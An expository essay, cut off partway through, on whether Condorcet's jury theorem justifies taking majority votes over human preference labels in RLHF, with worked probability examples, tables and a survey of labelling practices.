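# The Condorcet jury theorem as a justification for majority vote over preference labels

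## What are preference labels and where does majority vote enter?

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with one correct answer. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Political theorists have long used the theorem to defend juries and democratic assemblies. Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge which of two machine-written answers is better, and when several people judge the same pair, the developers often keep only the majority's choice. The theorem also seems to give a reason to trust that choice.

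The judgments in question are preference labels, which record which of two model outputs an annotator judged better, either by a stated criterion, such as helpfulness, or by the annotator's own liking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive. Annotators are people paid to label model outputs, often contractors or crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks through an online platform).

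### From one comparison to a trained system

After its first stage of training, a language model does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a large model that was given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators and facts about the calendar. Developers use several further kinds of training to turn such a model into an assistant. The kind that relies on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

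Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator, and the developer has the model write two answers. Answer A gives only a number of days. Answer B gives a longer period and adds friendly advice about containers and reheating. Five annotators read both answers under the same written instructions, and three choose A, so the developer records A as the winner. The dataset stores the comparison as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as (x, y⁺, y⁻). The triple does not record that two annotators chose B.

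Next the developer trains a reward model on many thousands of such triples. A reward model is a second model, usually a modified language model, that gives any answer to any prompt a single score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, r_A and r_B:

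$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Because only the gap between scores matters, nobody has to rate an answer in absolute terms.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. The verdict on rice now slightly pushes the language model towards brevity, or perhaps caution, in answers on other subjects too. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the triples, but the labels enter in the same form.

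Majority vote comes after the annotators' judgments and before the triple. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate step that arises only if more than one annotator has judged the output, though often only one has.

### Three ways of combining labels

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a plain majority vote to create a training signal for AI systems that write long research reports, a task with no answer key. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports written for more than 5,000 queries. At least three experts judged each pair independently, and the majority's choice became the label. The team rotated the experts across queries to reduce individual bias. It then used the labels to train a model to write scoring rubrics.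 A rubric earned +1 if it ranked the winning report above the losing one and −1 if it did not, whether the experts had all agreed or had split two to one.

Averaging takes into account how strongly annotators prefer one response. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators rated each of some 40,000 pairs on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. If the five annotators of the rice answers had given −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, the team would have kept the three scores in favour of A, averaged them to −1.67 and recorded the pair as −2, "better". The recorded score would not show that two annotators preferred B.

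The results do not always match a majority vote. If three annotators gave −1, −1 and +1, two of the three would prefer A, but the mean of −0.33 would round to zero, a tie, and the team left ties out of reward-model training. If even the three closest scores differed by more than two points, the team dropped the pair altogether because it judged that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

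The average of the votes can also be kept as a fraction. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose an option, as the training target. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts three public sets of human labels into vote counts, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Under such a scheme, the rice comparison enters training as 0.6 for A, so the label still reflects the minority's votes.

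The third practice is to collect one label per comparison and pool the labels when fitting the reward model, which uses a single set of scores to fit everyone's choices at once, so no vote takes place on any item. Early projects typically did this. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its team usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, although the most frequent of three labels matched the researchers' own choices more often than a single label did (77% against 72%).

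In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that most of their comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each because of cost. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so one ranking of nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons.

Collecting a single label per comparison still seems to be the common practice for training data in bulk. The strongest evidence is a passing remark in *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the public dataset MultiPref. MultiPref has four labels for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and its official labels follow the majority. *ResponseRank* trains on one of the four, drawn at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", and keeps the majority labels for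 evaluation. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* has a single labeler for most comparisons and several for a small subset. *MER 2026* (2026), a challenge for systems that recognise emotions in video, gives entrants 574 training comparisons with majority labels and 2,096 with one annotator's label.

This is thin support for a claim about a whole industry, because it rests on what a few research teams regard as normal, and Lambert notes that leading work is often hidden inside large technology companies. But cost also favors judging each comparison once. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A budget for 30,000 labels buys 30,000 comparisons judged once or 10,000 judged three times, and a developer who wants a reward model to handle every kind of request has reason to choose the larger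 set. Lambert estimates that a label from an AI model costs less than a cent, which is why some teams now use their human labels to guide AI annotators, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) does.

Several labels per item are more typical of smaller, more carefully built datasets and of test sets. Even there, a majority rule changes the outcome only when annotators disagree, and many teams filter out much or all of that disagreement. *HPSv3* (2025), which studies preferences between images, collected judgments from 9 to 19 annotators per pair and then trained only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. If that level means the winning side's share of the vote, even one dissenter among nineteen excludes a pair, because 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. The rice comparison, at three to two, would also have been excluded. For the test set of *MER 2026*, three annotators judged each of 1,000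 samples, and the organisers kept only the roughly 380 with consensus.

### What early developers said the labels were for

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were aligning their model partly to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labelling instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose their roughly 40 contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels.

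The data in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reflects the preferences of the researchers, of the contractors, who shaped it directly, and of OpenAI's customers, who influenced it through their prompts. The paper doesn't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. It also doubts that the average labeler's preference should always prevail, and suggests that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, labelers from that group might be given more weight.

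Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took a more hands-off approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They spot-checked how well workers wrote in conversation rather than selecting workers who agreed with the researchers, conjecturing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with heavier checking.

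That phrase is the closest either paper comes to Condorcet's theorem, but the set-up fits the theorem badly. Each pair of replies appeared in the middle of one worker's chat with the model, and that worker's choice of how to continue was the label, so the crowd never voted on a pair. The crowd was also small. When the team picked out its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Any wisdom of the crowd could come only from the reward model pooling choices made about different conversations.

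Coyne classifies the OpenAI annotators as extensions of the designers' judgment and the Anthropic annotators as sources of evidence. This distinction matters again when we ask what a label could be wrong about.

### Testimony or election

Three annotators chose the short answer about rice (A) and two chose the long one (B). One way to interpret these labels is the witness reading, which treats each label as fallible evidence about which answer is correct. The correct answer doesn't depend on the vote, because cooked rice stays safe for a certain time under given conditions whatever the annotators believe. The majority should prevail only to the extent that it is more likely to be right. The two votes for B are then probably errors, though they should also lower the developer's confidence in A. Reliable food-safety guidance in favour of B would overturn the result, however large the majority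 for A.

The other way is to treat the vote as an election. Perhaps all five annotators thought both answers safe enough, but three like brevity and two like a friendly tone. On this voter reading, a label expresses the annotator's own taste or will and counts because of who gives it. Nobody has made a mistake, though two annotators were outvoted. A defence of the outcome has to appeal to something like fairness, for instance that each annotator had an equal say, and checking a reference work cannot overturn it. But the choice of annotators matters a great deal, because another five with as good a claim to take part might have preferred the long answer.

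Writers on RLHF often treat preference labels as both votes and testimony. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. It gives two reasons: reasonable annotators may disagree, as voters normally do, and a labeler may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, which is a failing in a witness. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, leans towards treating labels as votes. It compares disagreement among annotators to a family's disagreement over a holiday, analyses both with the theory of voting rules, and mentions jury theorems only in passing. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in the same tradition that treats the method of aggregation as a normative choice rather than a neutral technical step.

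The instructions do not always make clear which reading applies. Lv and colleagues asked their experts which report they preferred overall, which sounds like a ballot, but also told them to consider completeness and coherence, as if asking for expert testimony. The same processing step can be sensible on one reading and hard to defend on the other. Wang and colleagues, for example, keep the three closest scores out of five. This is reasonable if the scorers are witnesses, since an outlying score may well come from someone who misread the task. If they are voters, the rule discards two people's ballots because of how they voted.

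## What does Condorcet's jury theorem prove about a majority?

Condorcet's theorem belongs to the witness reading of a vote, and it gives the probability that most of the witnesses are right. The modern version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents it, rests on three premises:

- There are two options, and exactly one of them is correct, however the vote turns out.
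- Every voter has the same competence: each picks the correct option with probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.
- The voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them erred tells us nothing about the others.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows through the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, and it approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

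Take three annotators who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 0.432, because there are three ways to pick the one who errs and each has probability 0.144. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number n of voters, the same sum runs over every possible correct majority:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

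Here k is the number of voters who are right, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing them. The formula gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Voters | p = 0.45 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 57.5% | 64.8% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 68.3% | 86.2% |
| 11 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 94.2% |
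| 101 | 15.6% | 84.4% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |

The column for 0.72 has a rough counterpart in OpenAI's early work on summaries, where agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for one label to 77% for the most frequent of three. If the researchers were always right, the majority of three independent annotators should have reached 81%. The shortfall may mean that the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, or that the researchers were sometimes wrong. If independent annotators were right 87% of the time, and the researchers were right 80% of the time and erred independently of them, the agreement rates would be almost exactly 72% and 77%.

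### Why the majority improves

The second conclusion, about the limit, is easier to prove. Under the premises, votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a very large group is almost certain to be close to p. If p is 0.6, about 60% of the group will be right, which is a majority.

The group size needed for a reliable majority depends on how far p exceeds one half. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on solving difficult problems reliably, shows that the probability of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). Because this bound depends on the square of p − ½, halving that margin means about four times as many voters are needed. To be right 95% of the time, a majority needs about 270 voters when p is 0.55, just under 70 when p is 0.6, and 13 when p is 0.72. With three to five labels per pair, the probability that the majority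 is right is well below 1 unless the annotators are very good.

What matters for such datasets is the first conclusion, that three labels are better than one and five better than three. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves it by asking when two extra voters can change the result. Suppose n = 2m + 1 people have voted and two more join them. The newcomers matter only if the first n were a single vote apart. They rescue the group if the majority was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right. They spoil the result if the majority was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. The two probabilities are:

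$$\text{rescue} = \binom{2m+1}{m+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\, p \qquad \text{spoil} = \binom{2m+1}{m+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(1-p)$$

They differ only in the last factor. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from adding two voters:

$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the sign depends on 2p − 1. If p is above one half, each extra pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right. If p is one half, extra voters change nothing. Below one half, they make the majority less likely to be right, so the best panel is a single person, and the values in the column for 0.45 fall. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) published much the same proof in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* because they could not find a compact one, although other writers had called the result straightforward.

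The formula also shows that the gains from extra labels shrink quickly. With p at 0.6, going from one label to three adds 4.8 percentage points to the majority's accuracy, from three to five another 3.5, and from five to seven 2.8. Going from one label to three never adds more than 9.6 points, whatever the annotators' competence, and it adds that much only when p is close to 0.79. This modest gain for three times the cost helps explain why developers so often prefer to buy more comparisons instead.

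The theorem covers only odd-sized groups because adding a fourth voter to a group of three doesn't make its majority more reliable if a coin toss settles ties. Under the theorem's premises, the fourth vote is as likely to turn a narrow wrong majority into a tie as a narrow right one. MultiPref has four labels per pair, so its majority labels would be no more accurate than those of three annotators unless its users drop the ties or give the experts' votes more weight.

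Real annotators are not equally competent, but these differences do not always make the majority less accurate. *More, better or different?*, a 2024 paper on jury theorems, contains an example of three jurors with an average competence of 0.7. If all three are at 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two are infallible and the third is right only 10% of the time, the majority is always right. But when competence varies, larger groups are not always more accurate. If two annotators who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Larger groups do better again if the developer draws each annotator at random from a large pool, since every vote then has the pool's average competence.

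### What a particular split tells us

The table describes a panel before it votes. Once a developer has the votes, the relevant probability is that the majority's choice is correct given how the votes split.

Return to the five annotators who split three to two in favour of the short answer about rice, and suppose each has competence p. If A is correct, three people were right and two were wrong, and the probability of these five votes is p³(1 − p)². If B is correct, the probability is p²(1 − p)³. The votes are therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is correct. Each vote for A multiplies the odds by that ratio and each vote for B divides them by it, so opposing votes cancel. If A and B were equally likely to be correct before the vote, then for h votes against k:

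$$\frac{P(\text{majority's option is correct})}{P(\text{other option is correct})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

The odds that the majority is right depend only on the margin, h − k. A three-to-two vote for A has a margin of one, so it gives the same odds as a single vote for A. If p is 0.6, the developer should be 60% confident in A after either vote, and also after a vote of 51 to 50.

This may seem to conflict with the 68.3% in the table for five voters at p = 0.6. But 68.3% is an average over all the splits that might occur:

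| Split among five | How often it occurs | Confidence in the majority's option |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| 4 to 1 | 33.6% | 77.1% |
| 3 to 2 | 57.6% | 60.0% |

All the benefit of having five annotators comes from the items on which at least four agree. On the rest, which are more than half of the total, the extra four labels add no confidence and show only that the item is a close one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a similar example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before the vote, but an 84.5% chance after a split of eight to six.

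The same paper shows that disagreement alone does not mean a panel has failed. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases. At any accuracy below 100%, such splits become nearly certain as the panel grows.

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) works out what the formula implies about the size of a majority. Under Condorcet's premises, a verdict of 507 to 493 deserves more confidence than a verdict of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. The vote share, 50.7% in the first case and 100% in the second, is therefore a poor guide to how much confidence a verdict deserves.

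This is an argument against rules that keep a label only if a large enough share of annotators agrees. The 95% threshold for the image dataset HPSv3, if it refers to the vote share, keeps a pair that nine annotators judged unanimously and drops one that split 15 to 4, even though the second pair has the larger margin (11 votes rather than 9). It also penalizes pairs for being judged by more annotators. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, nine annotators all choose the correct option in 39% of cases, but 19 do so in only 14%. List proves more generally that if the required share is higher than each annotator's probability of being right, the chance that the correct option reaches it falls towards zero as the group grows.

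Condorcet's formula assumed that both options were equally likely to be correct before the vote. List multiplies the odds from the vote by the prior odds. If a juror's competence is 0.6 and only one defendant in a thousand is guilty, 99% confidence in guilt requires a margin of 29 votes, compared with 12 when guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. The prior can matter for preference labels too. If response B comes from a stronger model that writes the better answer in 80% of pairs, the prior odds are four to one against response A. With labelers of the same 0.6 competence, a three-to-two vote for A then leaves only a 27% chance that A is correct.

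The margin alone determines how likely the majority is to be correct only if annotators are equally good at recognizing either option when it is the correct one. Suppose length impresses them, so they choose the long answer 80% of the time when it is correct but the short answer only 60% of the time when that is correct. A single vote for the long answer doubles its odds of being correct. Each additional pair of opposing votes multiplies those odds by two thirds, because a vote for the short answer is less common and therefore stronger evidence. After a three-to-two vote for the long answer, the short one is slightly more likely to be correct, and after a 51-to-50 vote it is almost certainly correct.

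A deeper problem is that the formula treats p as known. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, argue that the vote is evidence about how hard the question was. They start by treating every competence between one half and one as equally likely, then update on the votes. Under their formula, a unanimous jury of ten gives 99.95% confidence that the majority is right, while a vote of 56 to 44 gives only 88.4%, despite its larger margin. For the earlier cases, it gives 65.6% after three to two and 53.9% after 51 to 50. It also reverses the order of the two HPSv3 examples, with 99.9% for nine to nil and 99.4% for 15 to 4.

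Their assumption probably fits a labelling project better than List's does, since nobody knows in advance how hard a given pair of answers is. It partly justifies filters based on agreement, but it doesn't make the vote share a measure of confidence. A 60% share supports 65.6% confidence with five voters and about 98% with a hundred.

As a group of independent voters grows, the vote share settles at p, the probability that one of them gets this item right, while confidence in the majority's option keeps rising towards certainty. A developer who trains a reward model on a target of 0.6 is recording how often people choose A. On the witness reading, that frequency reflects the annotators' competence, and the probability that A is correct may be much higher.

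### Ratings, grades and more than two options

Many teams collect ratings instead of votes, and the law of large numbers applies to ratings where Condorcet's theorem does not. If annotators' ratings are independent and come from the same distribution, their average converges to the expected rating as the number of ratings grows. The expected rating equals the true rating only if errors are unbiased, meaning that ratings that are too high and ratings that are too low cancel out on average.

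This condition is hard to meet. Suppose A is slightly better than B, a true rating of −1 on the scale that Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer3, but a liking for friendly advice shifts ratings by an average of 1.5 points towards B. As more annotators are added, the mean will approach +0.5, which wrongly favours B. Some bias is unavoidable at the ends of a scale, because when the true rating is +3, the maximum, every mistake is too low.

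The median, or middle rating, needs a weaker condition. In *Democracy without Enlightenment*, Morreau (2020) proved a jury theorem for groups that adopt the median of their members' grades on an ordered scale. The graders must be independent and have the same distribution of errors. Their bias, defined as the difference between the probabilities of grading too high and too low, must be smaller than the probability of grading correctly. The median then becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of graders grows, and its probability of being correct approaches 1.

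The condition requires that, on average, fewer than half of the grades are too high and fewer than half are too low, so that the median is the correct grade. Individual graders can still be very poor. If each is right only 10% of the time, too high 47% of the time and too low 43%, the bias is 4 points and the theorem applies. If each is instead too high 55% of the time and too low 35%, the bias is 20 points, and the median of a large group will almost certainly be too high.

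In 1906, visitors to a cattle fair guessed the slaughtered weight of an ox, and Francis Galton found that their median guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight. Galton did not connect this with Condorcet. One case is not enough to show that errors usually balance out, but guessing a weight is the kind of task in which they might.

With more than two options, voters can each name their favourite, and the option with the most votes wins. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to this rule. Each voter must be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, but that likelihood can be below one half. If each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing the best of three answers and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others, a large enough group will almost certainly choose the best.

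The group may have to be very large, though. *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives* (Chierichetti, 2011) shows that, in a general setting where each voter receives a private hint about the best option, the number of voters needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of options. Going from two options to eight could therefore take 64 times as many voters.

Condorcet wanted to recover a whole ranking, a problem close to that of the OpenAI contractors who ranked four to nine answers at a time. He imagined voters who compare every pair of options and get each comparison right with the same probability, above one half. But the majorities on different pairs can form a cycle. In *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026) give an example with 13 voters, who prefer a to b by 8 votes to 5, b to c by 11 to 2, and c to a by 7 to 6, so no ranking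 agrees with all three majorities.

Condorcet advised dropping the weakest majority, here the one for c over a, which leaves the order a, b, c. With four or more options his instructions become ambiguous, and the nineteenth-century mathematician Isaac Todhunter complained that their "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel". The solution that theorists now accept came about a century later, and it is to choose the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable. Under Condorcet's assumptions, this ranking agrees with the most individual comparisons.

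### What the theorem leaves open

Dietrich and Spiekermann credit Laplace with the first formal proof of the theorem, in 1812. Scholars then largely forgot it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958. The political scientist Bernard Grofman seems to have given the theorem its present name in 1975. Black himself was not persuaded by the theorem, because he rejected the idea that an election has a correct result independent of the votes. The philosopher John Rawls also had doubts, because he thought voters influence one another too much to count as independent. Brian Barry, writing in 1965, was perhaps the first political theorist of the twentieth century to think the theorem important for democracy.

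The theorem's proof is beyond dispute, so the debate has always been about its premises. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat its second conclusion, that the majority's probability of being correct approaches 1 as the group grows, as a sign that at least one premise is wrong, because very large groups do make mistakes. Later theorems replace independence and competence with more realistic conditions. Some of these still imply that larger groups are more reliable, but not that their reliability approaches certainty.

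The theorem compares large groups with small ones under majority vote, so it doesn't show that majority vote is the best way to combine judgments. Shteingart and colleagues prove separately that no rule makes fewer errors than a simple majority if voters are independent and equally competent and both options are equally likely to be correct at the outset. When competence varies, a rule that gives more weight to more competent voters can make fewer errors.

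The theorem's most important assumption is that a correct answer exists, and the mathematics cannot show whether one does. If five people choose between two flavours of ice cream, anyone could assume a value of p and calculate a confidence level from the margin of the majority, even though neither choice is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer can come from a standard that people have constructed themselves, provided that the standard was in place before the vote and does not depend on the result.

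## What could a preference label be right or wrong about?

Condorcet's theorem applies only if something makes one option correct before anyone votes. According to Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), Condorcet assumed an ideal standard that ranks the options from best to worst. Dietrich and Spiekermann state more generally in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the correct option must not depend on who votes, what they discuss beforehand or the rule for combining their votes.

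Suppose a developer ignores this requirement and counts an answer as correct because most of the panel chose it. The majority is then always right, so adding annotators cannot make it more accurate. An annotator's competence becomes the probability of voting with the majority, which can be high without any knowledge of the answers. If three people each choose by tossing a coin, each of them is in the majority 75% of the time. In a panel of 101 coin-tossers, the figure drops to 54%. If a second panel preferred the other answer, both answers would count as correct.

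To apply the theorem to a label, a developer has to identify something the annotator could have been wrong about. There are several candidates, and a single dataset may contain all of them.

### Facts and written standards

Suppose a user asks for the correct dose of a medicine, and the two answers give different doses. Medical facts determine which dose is right, so an annotator who picks the other one has made a mistake. But both doses may be wrong, which breaks the theorem's premise that exactly one option is correct. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) allowed for this in a blind audit of model responses, where annotators could choose A, B, a tie or "both bad / cannot judge". Their instructions put correctness first, and length, fluency and politeness counted only when the responses were otherwise equal. The annotators also had a reference answer,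 though, and a developer who has one has little need for a vote. The theorem is more useful for questions that have a true answer nobody has looked up yet.

Practical advice can also be right or wrong. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes that developers judge a business plan or a clinical recommendation by its results, on measures chosen in advance, rather than by how well raters like it. On this view, an annotator who prefers one plan to another is predicting that it will do better on those measures. Advice about education might raise a student's earnings but reduce their autonomy, and Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide which result counts. Two annotators who expect the same consequences from each answer can still disagree about which is better if they have different goals in mind.

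A written rule can make a preference label correct or incorrect where the facts alone do not. In 2022, DeepMind asked annotators whether responses broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Suppose a user asks how to invest some savings, and response A names a share to buy while response B explains what a share is. Under the rule, B is better regardless of how annotators vote. If B also recommended spreading the money across many companies, the rule might not determine which response is better, and annotators would have to rely on their own opinions.

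Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how far written rules can replace personal opinion. They divided 60 annotators into three groups, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The results, including Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, were:

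| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings. An instruction to choose the more "helpful" answer is less specific than a definition, so it probably does not give annotators a common standard either. The detailed guidelines did produce a common standard, but high agreement alone does not show that the annotators applied it correctly, since they may all have misread the same clause.

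The wording of the question can change the labels even when the rule stays the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple codes for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. An item broke the code if it had any of three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each item, 20 people judged whether the features were present, and another 20 saw the code and judged whether the item broke it. The two questions should have had the same answer, but people found fewer violations when asked about them directly. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets and under 8 for clothing and comments.

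If 60% of people think that a meal has a forbidden feature but only 45% think that it breaks the code, majority votes of large panels on the two questions will almost certainly give opposite verdicts. At least one verdict is wrong if the code means exactly what its list of features implies. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude instead that judging a violation is a holistic process and that a developer cannot replace it with a checklist of facts. If so, the checklist did not quite match the standard that people were applying.

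Researchers can also build a correct answer into their materials. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs made to differ in quality. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for their comparisons and 0.15 for their rubric scores. But about two thirds of their preference for the better outputs was associated with length. An annotator may therefore have picked the correct output because it was longer, and an annotator who chooses that way would pick the wrong one when the longer output is worse.

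### What the designers would choose

In what Coyne calls the extension model of labelling, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and a label is correct if the designers would have made the same choice. Suppose a user asks for help planning a birthday party, and two answers give the same plan, one in an excited tone and one in a neutral tone. If the company wants its assistant to sound neutral, an annotator who picks the excited answer has made a mistake.

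OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries fits this model, since the team's goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". The InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting contractors.

The designers' judgment exists before the vote, so the theorem can apply. In the summary project, the majority of three labels matched the researchers less often than Condorcet's formula predicts for independent annotators. Under the extension model, the researchers' considered choice is correct by definition, so errors in that choice cannot explain the shortfall. Either the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, or the researchers' recorded labels did not always reflect their considered judgment.

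On the extension model, designers who disagree with a unanimous panel have no reason to defer to it. Even a reliable majority shows only what the designers want, which may be a poor choice. But if designers want the assistant to give the right dose of a medicine, and not just the dose they believe is right, Coyne would have them choose annotators who know about medicines, even if those annotators often contradict the designers.

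### What a community accepts

Under what Coyne calls the evidence model, designers use labels to learn something they could not settle by consulting themselves. The evidence may concern facts, such as the dose of a medicine, or the beliefs and preferences of a community. Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains offensive language. Answer A gives the lyrics in full, and answer B replaces the offensive words with asterisks. Whether most adults in a particular country would accept A is a fact about those adults that does not depend on how five annotators vote.

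If the annotators give their own opinions, the vote is a poll. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, point out that when no choice is correct in itself, one can still define the "correct" choice as the one a majority of an infinitely large population would make. Suppose 55% of the country's adults accept the uncensored lyrics. A randomly chosen adult then has a 0.55 probability of agreeing with the national majority, so competence is above one half by definition, and random selection makes the votes independent. The majority of a random panel of five matches the national majority 59% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 matches it 84% of the time.

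These guarantees depend entirely on the sampling. If the developer recruits from a group in which only 40% accept the lyrics, each annotator sides with the national majority with probability 0.4, and enlarging the panel makes the wrong result more likely. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing such differences between groups. Non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and a survey of eight countries found that views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied strongly. Before recruiting anyone, a developer therefore has to decide whose standards the labels should measure.

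The poll's result is the vote share. A majority label would be the same for a country split 55 to 45 as for one split 95 to 5, and Röttger and colleagues argue that reducing a survey to one label defeats its purpose. But the panels in most preference datasets are too small to measure a share. If three of five randomly chosen people accept the lyrics, the 95% confidence interval for the national share runs from about 15% to 95%. Narrowing that interval to ten points either side takes about 100 people. Röttger and colleagues describe one project that collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

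The developer could instead ask annotators to predict what most people would accept. A few perceptive observers might then do better than a representative sample. But the annotators' competence is no longer guaranteed, because they may all be wrong about public opinion in the same way.

Coyne draws out what these different targets imply for the design of a labelling project:

| | Designers' judgment | Facts | A community's views |
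|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People who judge as the designers do | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or people who understand the community well |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Is this true, given what you know? | Would most people find this offensive? |
| How to check labels | Against the designers' labels, or by agreement among annotators | By agreement among annotators | By neither method |
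| What to record | The winner | The winner | The vote share |

The suggested question about a community requires annotators to make a prediction. In a poll, the developer would ask whether the annotators themselves find the answer offensive. The advice to record only the winner on factual questions also seems hasty, because it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one, which is much stronger evidence.

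Combining choices from different columns can defeat a project's purpose. If a company wants to learn a community's standards but removes annotators who disagree with its designers, it will mostly learn the designers' standards.

### What is morally right

A user asks whether she should give up her holidays and donate the money to charity. According to answer A, people who can afford it have a strong obligation to help those in need, while answer B denies that any such obligation exists. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, uses this dispute to show why moral disagreement is harder to handle than other kinds. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, each one's belief is evidence, and the aim is to find the truth. If one wants to go skiing and the other snorkelling, the aim is a fair compromise. The two sides in the charity dispute may enjoy holidays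 equally and both want to do the right thing, so their disagreement isn't simply one of taste. But it isn't obvious that counting their opinions is a good way to find out who is right.

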